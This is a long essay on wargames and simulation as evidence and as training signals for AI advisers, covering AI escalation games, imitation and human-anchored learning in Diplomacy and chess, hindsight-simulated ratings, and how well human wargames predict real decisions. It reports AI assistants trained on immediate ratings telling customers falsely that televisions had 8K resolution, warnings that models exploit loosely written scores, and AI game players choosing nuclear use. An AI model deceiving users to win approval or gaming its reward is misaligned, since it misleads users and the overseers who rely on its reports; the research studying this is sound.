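A failure in a game is evidence against a plan or a player only if the game's design did not cause it. In Dark Winter, players struggled with a smallpox outbreak that spread much faster than Perla and McGrady think the disease would. Averch and Lavin (1964) had already studied this problem at RAND. Their *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* used three games to examine how a game's structure affects decisions and how escalation in games compares with escalation in real crises.

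In a recent example, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act for two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. In the first version, the players set their own aims, and the two states avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without nuclear demonstrations. In the third version, they instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

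Someone who saw only the third version might have concluded that the models tend to escalate. League and Dawson suggest that the objective was responsible, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't rule out Panda and Reddie's preferred explanation, which is training data. League and Dawson's players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, which may explain part of the difference in results.

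Even if the instruction caused the failure, the failure still matters, because governments do tell their staff to settle disputes on favourable terms. An AI adviser that responds to such an order with nuclear weapons has a serious fault, but the fault is in how it handles a certain kind of order, and a developer would correct that differently from a general tendency to escalate.

Games with human players can also produce failures that would not occur in real life. League and Dawson think that games push players towards action more than real life does. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) draws on the work of the researcher John Emery, who suspects that highly abstract, computer-assisted games make nuclear use more likely because they hide the ethical consequences of a conflict. The choice of players also matters. In the 1950s RAND games described in *Moral Choices Without Moral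 Language*, a nuclear launch may have had more to do with the mathematicians playing than with the crisis.

Researchers can test for this by changing the suspect feature and playing again, as League and Dawson did with Red's instructions. They can also trace a failure to the step that caused it and check that step outside the game. This is easy for Grierson's 1905 game, because the Admiralty could count its ships. The seized bridge is harder to check, but a historian could look for past crises in which one government took another's silence for weakness. If the plan failed because the referee ruled that the mediator would refuse the call, someone can ask the mediator whether that is true.

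These checks require few resources compared with a war, so failures are worth investigating even when many turn out to be false alarms. Acting on a failure without checking it is riskier, because a government might abandon a sound plan or fortify the wrong pass.

A developer could turn confirmed failures into comparison labels, for example by marking silence as worse than a public statement in the border game. A model could learn from these labels what to avoid, but not which of the remaining options is best. Training on the failures also spoils them as a test. If the model later made a public statement in the border game, that wouldn't show whether it had learned something about how governments misread each other or only how to respond in that game.

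## The case for training AI on human play and simulated outcomes

Duffy (2026) argues in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* that text from the internet teaches a model to predict words, whereas a game gives it feedback on its decisions. Duffy has a commercial interest in this claim because he runs Good Start Labs, which trains models on games. The company trained an open Chinese model on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal, and he reports gains on unrelated work such as customer support.

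### Playing the same crisis twice

A game can compress three years of border politics into an afternoon, so a model can trigger a neighbour's defence pact, see the consequences, and try again the same day. If its decisions start a war in the game, nobody is killed. Each attempt also ends in a score, so the developer doesn't need a diplomat to assess every plan.

With only these advantages, a developer would still struggle to tell which decisions were good. If every crisis starts differently, a good ending may come from a good decision or from an easy start. Replay avoids this problem because the developer can save the game when the neighbour's brigades appear and run it again from there with a different choice, which is never possible with real history.

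The arithmetic of training also depends on replaying the same position. Will Brown leads applied research at Prime Intellect, which provides tools for training models in this way. His *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that a reward becomes useful for learning through an "advantage", the reward for one attempt minus a baseline. Suppose a model plays the border crisis eight times from the same saved position. It sends a brigade four times and scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, then calls the mediator four times and scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The average of all eight scores is 0.575, which can serve as the baseline. The brigade runs average 0.075 below it and the mediator runs 0.075 above it, so training makes the model a little more likely to call the mediator. Eight runs are far too few to rule out luck, but a developer can run the simulation thousands of times.

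Human players can't replay a crisis with only one choice changed. The same players would remember how the first attempt ended, and a new team would change the people as well as the choice. Exact replay therefore requires software to play every role, and it compares two simulated outcomes.

Brown values simulators because the designer controls the starting state, and he thinks designers can make them faithful by checking them against records of real use. This is plausible for an airline's refund system, which produces thousands of real cases a week, but a simulator of border crises would have very few real cases to check against. Brown also warns that a model may exploit a loosely written score.

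### Imitating recorded choices

The simplest way to use human play is to train a model on demonstrations alone, a method called behavioural cloning. It requires no score or simulator, but the demonstrations must come from good players.

An AI trained to imitate good players may not play as well as they do. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a family of chess programs that learned by imitation from roughly 10 million online games at each of several skill levels. The version that copied players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted their next move 53% of the time, yet it played hundreds of rating points below them. The weakest versions seem to have played better than the players they copied, probably because beginners make different mistakes and averaging removes many of them.

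Jacob and colleagues suspect that strong players plan further ahead, which a program can't learn by copying moves alone. When they let the strongest Maia model look ahead before choosing a move, its accuracy at predicting human moves rose by about one percentage point. With some settings, it was more accurate and also won over 90% of games against the version that didn't look ahead. A record of a cabinet's orders may also leave out the planning behind them, which is another reason to want verbatim notes of its debate.

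Imitation can also go wrong on the choices that matter most. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from human drivers. The model will copy drivers who roll through stop signs. And because most driving is routine, it can improve its average score by better predicting how people drift on a wide road, while getting worse at avoiding a rare hazard. Crisis games are also mostly routine, since a team may send forty ordinary messages and make one decision that starts a war.

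Developers can train AI to copy how people talk as well as what they do. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label messages from human games for eight tactics, including reasoning, compliments and apologies. Use of each tactic correlated weakly (0.13 to 0.24) with how much territory a player gained that year. Language models negotiated differently from people, and training them on human games reduced the difference. But sounding more like people makes a model a better negotiator only if the people it copied were good at negotiating.

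### Seeking a higher score while staying close to human play

To do better than the people it learned from, a model needs a signal other than their examples, such as a score. In chess and Go, programs became stronger than any human by playing against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. The board game Diplomacy is harder because a player needs allies. Seven players compete for 34 "supply centres" on a map, make private deals that nobody has to keep, and then reveal their moves simultaneously.

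An earlier program from Meta, trained by self-play without human data, was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in the full game when the other six players behaved like humans. It had learned conventions that only its own copies shared. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that programs that develop their own messages would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

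Jacob and colleagues' solution was to let the model seek a higher score but charge it for straying from human play. They first train an imitation model, called the anchor, which gives the probability that a human would choose each action. The program then maximises its expected score minus a penalty, which is a number λ times the distance between its own probabilities and the anchor's. (The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.) The solution is a simple rule:

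probability of action *a* ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*)/λ)

Here τ(*a*) is the anchor's probability for action *a*, and Q(*a*) is the program's estimate of the action's score, given what the other players are likely to do.

Suppose that in the border crisis 80% of human players send a brigade and 20% call the mediator, and that the program estimates a score of 0.5 for the brigade and 0.7 for mediation. With λ at 0.1, the brigade gets a weight of 0.8 × e⁵, or about 119, and mediation gets 0.2 × e⁷, or about 219, so the program chooses mediation 65% of the time. If λ is 1, the program stays closer to the human players' choices and chooses mediation only 23% of the time. If λ is 0.02, the difference in scores outweighs the human preference for the brigade, and the program almost always chooses mediation.

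The rule makes the program unlikely to choose very unusual moves. With λ at 0.1, a move that one human in ten thousand would make needs an expected score about 0.92 higher than the usual move's, on a scale from 0 to 1, to be chosen as often. This protects the program from strange moves that look good because its estimates are wrong. It could also keep the program from choosing good moves that hardly anyone has thought of.

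Meta's best-known use of the rule was Cicero, which played Diplomacy with full negotiation in 2022. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues started from 125,261 games people had played online. About 40,000 of these included conversation, with a total of 12.9 million messages. Cicero used the anchoring rule mainly to predict the other players. If England promised to withdraw its fleet, the anchor gave the withdrawal a higher probability. Cicero had no separate lie detector to check such a promise, but it also estimated whether England would gain by breaking it.

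For its own moves, Cicero kept the human penalty but set λ to only 0.003 and took the best option. At that setting, mediation would win in the border example with an expected lead of 0.005. Cicero then planned moves for itself and the player it was talking to, wrote messages to fit those plans, and filtered out messages that were nonsensical or revealed too much.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. It scored an average of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. But it used conversation only to choose the current turn's moves and did not model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. A government deciding whether to keep a promise to an ally would need to consider those later effects.

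Later work suggests that Cicero won more through planning than through conversation. In a survey described in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), players generally found humans more transparent and more cooperative than Cicero, although the average human lost to it. This fits the results of Diplodocus, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained to play Diplomacy without messages. Two versions of it ranked first and third in 200 games with 62 human participants. An anchored program can still surprise experts. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Diplodocus once moved into Austria's home territory early in a game, which players often treat as an act of war, and finished in an extremely strong position.

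Newer programs need less specialised training. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a general language model towards the same anchored rule, using an estimated 1.5% of Cicero's training data. In games without messages against a mixed pool of programs, it scored 23.0% and Cicero scored 20.8%, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. They did not test it against people, so its higher score doesn't show that it would be a better ally for them. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game with no special training.

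Human-anchored training requires data from different players than plain imitation does. An anchor used to predict other people should be based on typical players, including mediocre ones, because the model will meet people like them. The method also needs an appropriate score, because training toward the score moves the model away from human habits. Diplomacy's rules supply such a score. In the border crisis, a score that gave too little weight to alliances would move an adviser away from the views of cautious officials who had been right to worry about those alliances. Records of crisis games are also much scarcer than records of Diplomacy.

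### Rating advice after its simulated consequences

Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. A person who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess. Training then rewards the model for making people optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove this incentive with "hindsight simulation", which shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

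Liang and colleagues mainly tested a shopping assistant. For example, a simulated customer wants a television with 8K resolution and can buy one of three sets or nothing. The assistant can see all the features, but the customer has to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, simulated what happened after the purchase, and picked the better conversation from each pair. The team collected 11,000 such comparisons for each type of advice, including restaurants and online courses.

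Each simulated customer's real result was scored from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When one small model was trained on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction was 0.97, also on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' real result was −0.71. One assistant trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training the small model on hindsight ratings instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the real result to 0.18.

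Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another model with 200 people. Participants rated the assistant after choosing a product and again after learning whether it met their needs.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the choice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
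| How well the customer really did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret, based on returned purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants seemed almost equally good until the outcome was known. A cabinet choosing between two advisers on the evening of the crisis would have the same difficulty telling them apart, and might not find out for years which was better.

The method needs a faithful simulator, but perhaps not a perfect one. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulating model with the assistant's own smaller model, customers still did better than under immediate ratings, with a score of 0.12 instead of 0.18. They explain that the simulator works separately from the assistant's sales talk, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

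That takes away a reason to deceive, but it doesn't correct the simulator's mistakes. If every neighbour in the simulator backs down when a brigade arrives, an honest adviser will still learn to recommend sending brigades. The true answer in the shopping test was in a table of product features, but there is no such table for what a neighbouring government will do in three years.

Simulations can also miss consequences that appear only after a long delay. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater can miss when the simulation stops early. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, then after *N* further steps the rater can miss up to γ^(*N*+1) of the greatest possible difference between two pieces of advice. With yearly steps and γ at 0.9, three years of simulation could miss up to 66% of that difference, and ten years up to 31%. This hardly affects a shopping assistant,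 because most of what matters about a television shows up soon after delivery. For complex processes with many stages, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough.

Hindsight can also make a rating unfair. A rater who knows about the defence pact may mark down the brigade even if nobody could have foreseen the pact. Brown recommends having several models review a finished run for mistakes and turning their findings into questions for grading later runs, but he cautions that the models can agree and still be wrong. Rating a choice on its average result over many replays would be fairer, because a freak outcome would count for little.

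### Testing a training process in many worlds

In his talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai (2025), a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed using simulation to test the "alignment process", meaning the code that produces a trained model, instead of testing one finished model. Developers would run the same code in many simulated worlds, each with its own simulated people and training data. In each world, a small program would determine whether the resulting AI had caused a disaster.

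To test an AI adviser on border crises, developers might build a simulated world with its own states, history and newspapers, and train the adviser from scratch on that world's writing. The world's governments would consult the adviser for thirty simulated years, and the developers would then compare the number of wars with the number in the same world without the adviser. This is replay on a much larger scale, and it lets people observe long-run consequences that would be too slow or dangerous to test in reality.

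The proposal comes with a statistical guarantee. If a training process leads to disaster in 1% of worlds, its chance of getting through 299 independently drawn worlds without one is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A process that passes all 299 therefore probably leads to disaster in fewer than 1% of worlds drawn the same way. Kalai says that for the guarantee to cover the real world, it would have to be a plausible draw from the same collection. He argues that a broad range of worlds is more likely to expose a problem than one attempt to copy reality, which gives no guarantee if the copy is wrong.

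Using many simulated worlds helps only if they differ in the right respects. If the designers of all 299 worlds wrongly believe that frightened governments back down, every world will repeat that mistake. Kalai mentions that the simulators might be too strict or too simple, and that the method is expensive because every world needs its own training run. He had no paper on the idea when he gave the talk, so it is better to treat it as a research direction than as a usable method.

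Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have since worked out a related idea in detail, using requirements instead of worlds. Each requirement has its own set of situations, a scoring method and a passing score. A model gets no credit for exceeding the passing score, so an adviser couldn't make up for starting a war by writing excellent routine messages. The developer trains the model on some requirements and tests it on new ones from the same family.

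Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing it takes to estimate how much worse a model does across the whole family of requirements than on those it trained on. They measure performance by the average squared shortfall, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, their simplest method needs 3,506 newly drawn requirements with ten fresh examples of each, plus the same total number of examples from the training requirements. A defence ministry could write a few dozen requirements for a border adviser, such as answering the mediator's calls and never firing first, but it would have trouble writing thousands, and more trouble showing that they were a fair sample of what good judgment requires over decades. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people really want.

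## Do people choose in wargames as they would in a real crisis?

People who use wargames as evidence generally assume that players choose roughly as officials would. Researchers can rarely check this directly, because they would have to observe the same decision in a game and in a real crisis. Instead, they have given the same problem to game players and survey respondents, compared games with different designs, repeated a game with many teams, and looked back at games that came before real events.

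### One question, two methods

Strategists have argued since the 1950s about nuclear weapons with small or specialised effects. Some expect these weapons to prevent war by making threats more believable, while others expect leaders to find them easier to use. Reddie and Goldblum studied this question with an online wargame, SIGNAL, and a survey.

In SIGNAL, three players control the invented countries of Green, Purple and Orange for five rounds. Only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Players score points by building towns and bases, collecting resources and keeping their territory. In each round, they place tokens on the map to show where they might act, lay cards face down to prepare actions, and then decide which actions to carry out. Fixed rules determine the results.

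In 209 control games, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroys six spaces on the map. In 216 treatment games, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one space and a weapon that disables the infrastructure on one space with an electromagnetic pulse. Some players joined through a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and others through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

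The survey's 208 respondents advised the leader of an invented state through three stages of a crisis. An adversary planned a military base in a nearby country, then an unknown attacker struck the state's computers, and finally the state faced a nuclear threat. The survey randomly gave both sides either only high-yield weapons or the smaller ones too. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked.

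The published regression coefficients imply these percentages:

| | High-yield weapons only | Smaller weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| SIGNAL games in which someone used a nuclear weapon | 73% | 73% |
| The same, leaving out the last round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey respondents who recommended using one | 33% | 64% |

The smaller weapons made a large and statistically significant difference in the survey but no clear difference in the game. (The survey coefficient is 1.316 in the article's table and 1.136 in its text, but the effect is large either way.) The survey and game estimates are about three and a half standard errors apart, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

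*Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023), a set of slides from the American weapons laboratory that helped build SIGNAL, lists 210 control games, one more than the article's 209. The article left out games that ended early, lost a player or lacked a completed questionnaire, so one more exclusion could explain the difference. A single game would hardly affect the result.

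The slides also report no statistically significant difference in nuclear use and correctly add that the results hold without the last round, when players know that nobody can retaliate afterwards. But the estimated increase in the odds of nuclear use with the smaller weapons grows from 2% over the whole game to 24% without that round. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Over the whole game, the true change in the odds could plausibly be anything from a fall of a third to a rise of more than half. The games therefore don't show whether small weapons make nuclear use more likely.

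One reason for the gap may be that survey respondents face no consequences for recommending a nuclear strike, whereas a player in SIGNAL has to spend a token to prepare an attack, and the victim can hit back. Respondents with the smaller weapons also had three nuclear options instead of one, which gave them more chances to pick at least one. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each respondent's top recommendation, nuclear use fell to about 9% with high-yield weapons alone and 15% with the smaller ones, and the difference was no longer significant.

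Players use nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of SIGNAL matches, which makes the game an odd model of a world where no government has used one since 1945. Reddie and Goldblum describe SIGNAL as rich and immersive. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, who designed it, are more modest in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (2022). They say it provides neither the immersion of a tactical wargame nor the contact with professional policymakers that a seminar game can offer. They kept the countries abstract so that players would respond to a strategic problem instead of guessing what a particular state would do.

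The game and the survey disagree, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to how small nuclear weapons would affect real leaders' choices, and both could be wrong.

### Two Cold War Games at RAND

Results can differ just as much between two games. In the 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists played separate games, both of which RAND staff called the Cold War Game. The mathematicians soon used nuclear weapons in theirs, while the social scientists never did. The political scientist John Emery tries to explain this difference in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*.

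In the mathematicians' game, the players jointly ran 19 countries with simple economies based on five commodities. They could see one another's boards. A table set the damage from a hydrogen-bomb attack in advance, at up to 60% of a country's capital and 40% of its population. In one early game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened by bombing each other, and a player representing the Middle East then occupied both. The last game ended in atomic war after about two simulated years.

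RAND's social scientists thought this absurd and designed their own game, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The fourth game lasted a month and took up nearly all the working time of its players, who included three senior American diplomats. W. P. Davison of RAND observed that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious when they had to make the decisions in the game. Emery argues that the game's realism engaged the players' emotions, which in turn brought out a moral restraint they rarely put into words.

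Davison's observation is useful because it compares the same people's published opinions with their choices in a game. It suggests that what someone recommends in an article poorly predicts what they will do as a player. It doesn't show that they would be equally cautious in office. Davison also advocated the method and later ran such games himself.

The two games also differed in more than realism. Diplomats and specialists on particular countries played the social scientists' version, while only one political scientist played the mathematicians' version. The social scientists kept moves secret, and their referees could reject a move as infeasible or question a player about it. They also wanted a slow game with plenty of discussion. In one game, the Soviet team adopted a peaceful foreign policy that divided the NATO allies, so the American team may never have been in a situation where a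 nuclear strike looked useful.

The instructions differed too. The social scientists told every team except the American one to act as it thought its government would. A Soviet team that held back may have done so because its players thought Moscow would, whatever they themselves felt about nuclear war.

Emery acknowledges that it is "not certain why" the mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons so readily. They may have been testing the limits of the game or not taking it seriously. RAND recorded the main two-week game in 1954 but no longer has a machine that can play the recordings.

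To separate the effect of the players from that of the design, RAND would have needed mathematicians to play the immersive game and diplomats to play the abstract one, several times each. There were only a handful of games, and almost everything differed between them, so Emery's explanation is reasonable but hard to test against the others.

### One crisis, 115 teams

The International Crisis Wargame, a series about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, had 580 players, so it avoids the problem of small samples. Schneider and colleagues ran it at 11 locations, one of them online, and each team played the cabinet of an invented country for about three hours.

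In the milder of two scenarios, a neighbouring state stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and claims the territory. A third of the teams put their nuclear forces on alert, but none used them. In the second scenario, the neighbour invades and prepares its own nuclear forces. This time 81% of teams went on alert and 9% used nuclear weapons.

Teams were randomly assigned cyber capabilities, and their use of nuclear weapons depended on which ones they got. Of the teams that could attack the neighbour's nuclear command system and had no weakness in their own, 21% used nuclear weapons. Of the teams with both the cyber weapon and the weakness, 11% did, and no other team used nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues conclude that confidence in a cyber weapon is more dangerous than fear of one. The random assignment supports this conclusion, but the 21% probably represents only about half a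 dozen teams.

In the harsher scenario, just over 30% of the teams without such a cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway. Although no opponent or referee was there to object, this is some of the better evidence that players bring real beliefs into a game, because nothing in the briefing suggested that their country had the weapon. Officials who overrate cyber weapons in a game may well do so at work too.

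Repeating the game 115 times makes the results more precise but no closer to a real crisis, because if the booklet makes an invasion seem too remote, it does so for every team. More than half of the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16% claimed nuclear expertise, and 18% were students or just starting their careers.

### Senior officials and nuclear restraint

Pauly studied 26 Cold War games whose players were more senior. According to Emery, they used nuclear weapons in only two. In both, American troops faced serious defeat, and the participants later regretted the decision.

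It is hard to know how much restraint the other games required. Ludvik complains that Pauly describes most of the scenarios in a few words, such as "Poland crisis" for POLEX I. NATO did not intervene when Soviet troops put down revolts in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, so it is no surprise that it did not use nuclear weapons. If POLEX I resembled those events, we can learn very little from its players' restraint.

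Another game, DETEX, is more informative. Its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and low-risk as they could, but the players representing American policymakers still did not see how using them would deter further attacks.

The games in this section produced very different rates of nuclear use:

| Game | Players | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| SIGNAL | Laboratory volunteers and online workers | About 73% of games |
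| RAND mathematicians' game | Mostly mathematicians | Several times |
| RAND social scientists' game | Diplomats and specialists | None in 4 games |
| International Crisis Wargame, milder scenario | Mixed, many senior professionals | No teams |
| International Crisis Wargame, harsher scenario | Mixed, many senior professionals | 9% of teams |
| Games Pauly studied | Senior officials and strategists | 2 of 26 games |

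Some crises were much more severe than others, so these rates do not estimate the same thing. But they show how much a developer's choice of game would matter. A model would learn that nuclear weapons are a normal part of winning if it were trained to imitate SIGNAL players, but that people almost never use them if it were trained on the records Pauly read.

The record since 1945 fits the cautious games better, but it is a weak test of them. If every real crisis carried the same 8% risk as Pauly's games, 20 crises in a row would still pass without nuclear use about one time in five, so the real risk could be 8% or far lower. The record does count against SIGNAL's 73% rate as a guide to real crises, because at that rate even three crises in a row would pass without nuclear use only about 2% of the time. But its designers built SIGNAL to compare one set of weapons with another, and that comparison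 could be right even if the overall rate is wrong.

*Politically unthinkable* (2024) asks why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice, and argues that scenario writers should include political factors seen in real crises and wars. If leaving these out makes nuclear use look easier than it is, even games with very experienced players could be biased toward nuclear use.

### Whether the players need to be experts

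Senior officials are busy, so researchers could collect far more data by using students, but the evidence on whether students are good substitutes is mixed. Ludvik reports Pauly's finding that senior players were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Jacquelyn Schneider says in a Hoover Institution interview that expertise matters in technical and tactical games but less in games of grand strategy, where many undergraduates play much as professionals do. In SIGNAL, games with more national-security professionals did not have a significantly different rate of nuclear use.

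The political scientist Joshua Kertzer looked for a general answer in 26 studies that had run the same experiment on political elites, such as politicians or military officers, and on ordinary people. Each experiment varied some detail and measured how much people's answers changed. The effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on the public in 39 of 162 comparisons. So many comparisons will produce some differences by chance, and after Kertzer corrected for this, 19 remained significant, or about 12%.

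This is less reassuring for researchers who use students than it sounds. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, point out that two groups will also look alike if an experiment affects neither. They removed 23 comparisons without a real political treatment and combined similar ones, leaving 90. With the same correction, the share with a significant difference rose to 23%. Only 30 experimental changes significantly affected elites, and 19 of those had a significantly different effect on the public.

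That last figure probably overstates the gap, because selecting cases where elites reacted strongly also selects some where they did so by chance. Even so, Guntermann and Lenz show that Kertzer's 12% can't be taken to mean that ordinary people will usually respond as officials do. The figure may be low partly because many of these experiments did not affect anyone.

Kertzer also found that elite and public opinions on foreign policy were more alike than critics of student samples might expect. Across twelve rounds of surveys between 1975 and 2018, the correlation between them ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for differences such as age and education. But this is evidence about what people say in surveys. In the border crisis, students and ministers might give the same opinion on sending troops, while only the ministers would know how to get the army to send just one brigade. Even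 if students and ministers made the same choice in a game, both might make a different one in a real crisis.

### Vietnam, the Pacific war and Hurricane Katrina

Some games resembled later real events, so people can compare the two. The 1964 Sigma games on escalation in Vietnam are among the most striking examples. Their players included McGeorge Bundy and CIA director John McCone.

Schneider told the Hoover Institution that the players escalated by answering each enemy move with a slightly stronger one. The games indicated that this would do little to defeat the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, and that military involvement would be long and expensive. The control team also worried about public opinion at home, and events proved it right. According to Schneider, the officials ignored these results and recommended the same policies in office. The United States began sustained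 bombing of North Vietnam in early 1965.

Schneider presents this as a puzzle about why leaders ignore good forecasts. It is also one of the few cases in which the same people faced a similar choice in a game and in reality. They chose gradual escalation both times, as we would expect if players behave in games as they do in office. But officials were already discussing escalation in 1964 and may have brought an existing plan into the game, so the match could reflect a settled policy more than a general similarity between how people choose in games and in crises.

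The successful forecast came largely from the control team's rulings, so it is evidence of that team's judgment about Vietnam rather than the players'. Schneider's account also lists what the games got right but not what they got wrong, and predictions that a war will be long and expensive are correct fairly often.

The US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s have an even better reputation, and Perla and McGrady count them as a success. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who led the Pacific Fleet, later wrote that officers had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing surprised them except the kamikaze attacks near the end. People did act on these games, because many of the players went on to command the ships.

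Nimitz made his remark after a victory, and he was a former student of the college that ran the games. If officers play a war in enough different ways, some version will resemble almost anything that happens. His remark suggests that the games gave officers a wide range of possibilities to think about, but it doesn't show that they could have predicted which one would happen, or that they fought in the games as they later fought at sea.

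Perla and McGrady's example of a failure is a game that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) played in July 2004. In the game, a hurricane flooded New Orleans and stranded many people, as Hurricane Katrina did in August 2005. But the game had water pouring over the levees, whereas many of the real levees broke. It also had more than 60,000 deaths, while Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people. Planners were still working on plans based on the game when Katrina struck.

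The FEMA game was a fairly good forecast but poor preparation. The navy's games prepared people well, whether or not they forecast anything. A game's reputation can therefore depend largely on what its sponsors did afterwards, and even a game that correctly forecast an event may be a poor guide to how the people in charge would behave when it came.

### The missing denominator

People remember these games because of what happened later. To know whether games predict events better than chance, we would also need to count the games that predicted events that never happened, and the events that no game predicted.

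Suppose governments play 400 games, each about a different border dispute. In 40 of them, the neighbour attacks, and in four of those 40 disputes a real attack follows within five years. People write articles calling these four games prophetic. In the other 360 games, the neighbour stays quiet, but a real attack follows in 36 of those disputes. The chance of a real attack is therefore 10% whether or not the neighbour attacked in the game, so the games had no value as forecasts, which nobody could discover from the four famous cases alone.

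Such a count would be difficult to make for real games. Governments keep many of their games secret, and Schneider says that recent reports are written for the sponsor and tend to omit anything embarrassing. Anyone making the count would also have to define a hit before looking at what happened. Otherwise they could score the FEMA game as a hit because New Orleans flooded in it, or as a miss because it got the levees and the deaths wrong.

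A useful warning can also look like a false one. If the neighbour seizes an undefended bridge in a game, and the government then defends the real bridge, the neighbour may never try to seize it. Whoever keeps the count would need to record whether anyone acted on the game's result, and ideally would compare those cases with similar disputes in which nobody did.

Even a complete count would mainly measure how well games forecast events, not whether players choose as ministers would. A referee who knows the region can correctly foresee a war even if the players behave nothing like ministers. Players can also behave exactly as ministers would in a crisis that never happens.

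### What a direct test would need

A direct test would compare the choices that the same people make in a game and in a real decision that closely resembles it. Wars are too rare for this, but some serious decisions recur, such as whether a foreign ministry should withdraw embassy staff from a capital that is becoming dangerous. Researchers could have the officials responsible play games about plausible crises in particular capitals, with the same colleagues and similar reports and deadlines to those they would have in a real crisis. If one of those crises later occurred, the researchers could compare what the officials did with what they had chosen in the game.

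Officials who play the game after the real decision will remember what they did and may want to justify it. If they play beforehand, the game may change what they do later, as Perla and McGrady hope it will. Researchers could check for this by randomly choosing which officials play beforehand. If those officials went on to withdraw staff about as often as the ones who hadn't played, the game probably didn't change their decisions much.

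Researchers would also have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose officials keep the staff in place 80% of the time, both in games and in reality. Even if each person's game choices had nothing to do with their real ones, the two would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). With 100 pairs of decisions, the researchers would want to see at least 78 matches before concluding that a person's choices in the game were related to their choices in reality.

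The same officials should also answer a one-page survey about each crisis. If the survey predicted their real choices as well as the game did, the game would have added expense without improving the predictions. The comparison would also help settle the disagreement that Reddie and Goldblum found between the two methods, because both could be checked against real decisions.

No game can reproduce the stakes of a real crisis, because no one's life is at risk. But real withdrawals range from precautions during protests to airlifts under fire, so researchers could check whether game choices match real ones less often as the danger grows. If they do match less often, that would be a reason to trust games about nuclear war even less, although it would not show which way real leaders would differ from the players.

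## Does success in a game predict good decisions over years?

Players who do well in games might make good decisions later in life, even if they decide differently in games than at work. If so, a developer could learn from the best players' records even if the game wasn't lifelike. Wars and diplomatic crises are too rare to test this, but business schools have run management games since the late 1950s, and researchers can follow the students' careers.

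### Business games and careers five years on

Wolfe and Roberts (1983), in *A Longitudinal Study of the External Validity of a Business Management Game*, followed 142 graduating business students. Each student had run a simulated company alone for ten weekly rounds, competing against seven others. The results counted for 55% of the course grade, so the students had good reason to try. Five years later, 82 of them answered questions about their careers.

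Students who had earned more in the game tended to have higher salaries. The correlation was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With only 82 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.44. The correlations between game results and promotions were weaker, between 0.10 and 0.20, and not statistically significant.

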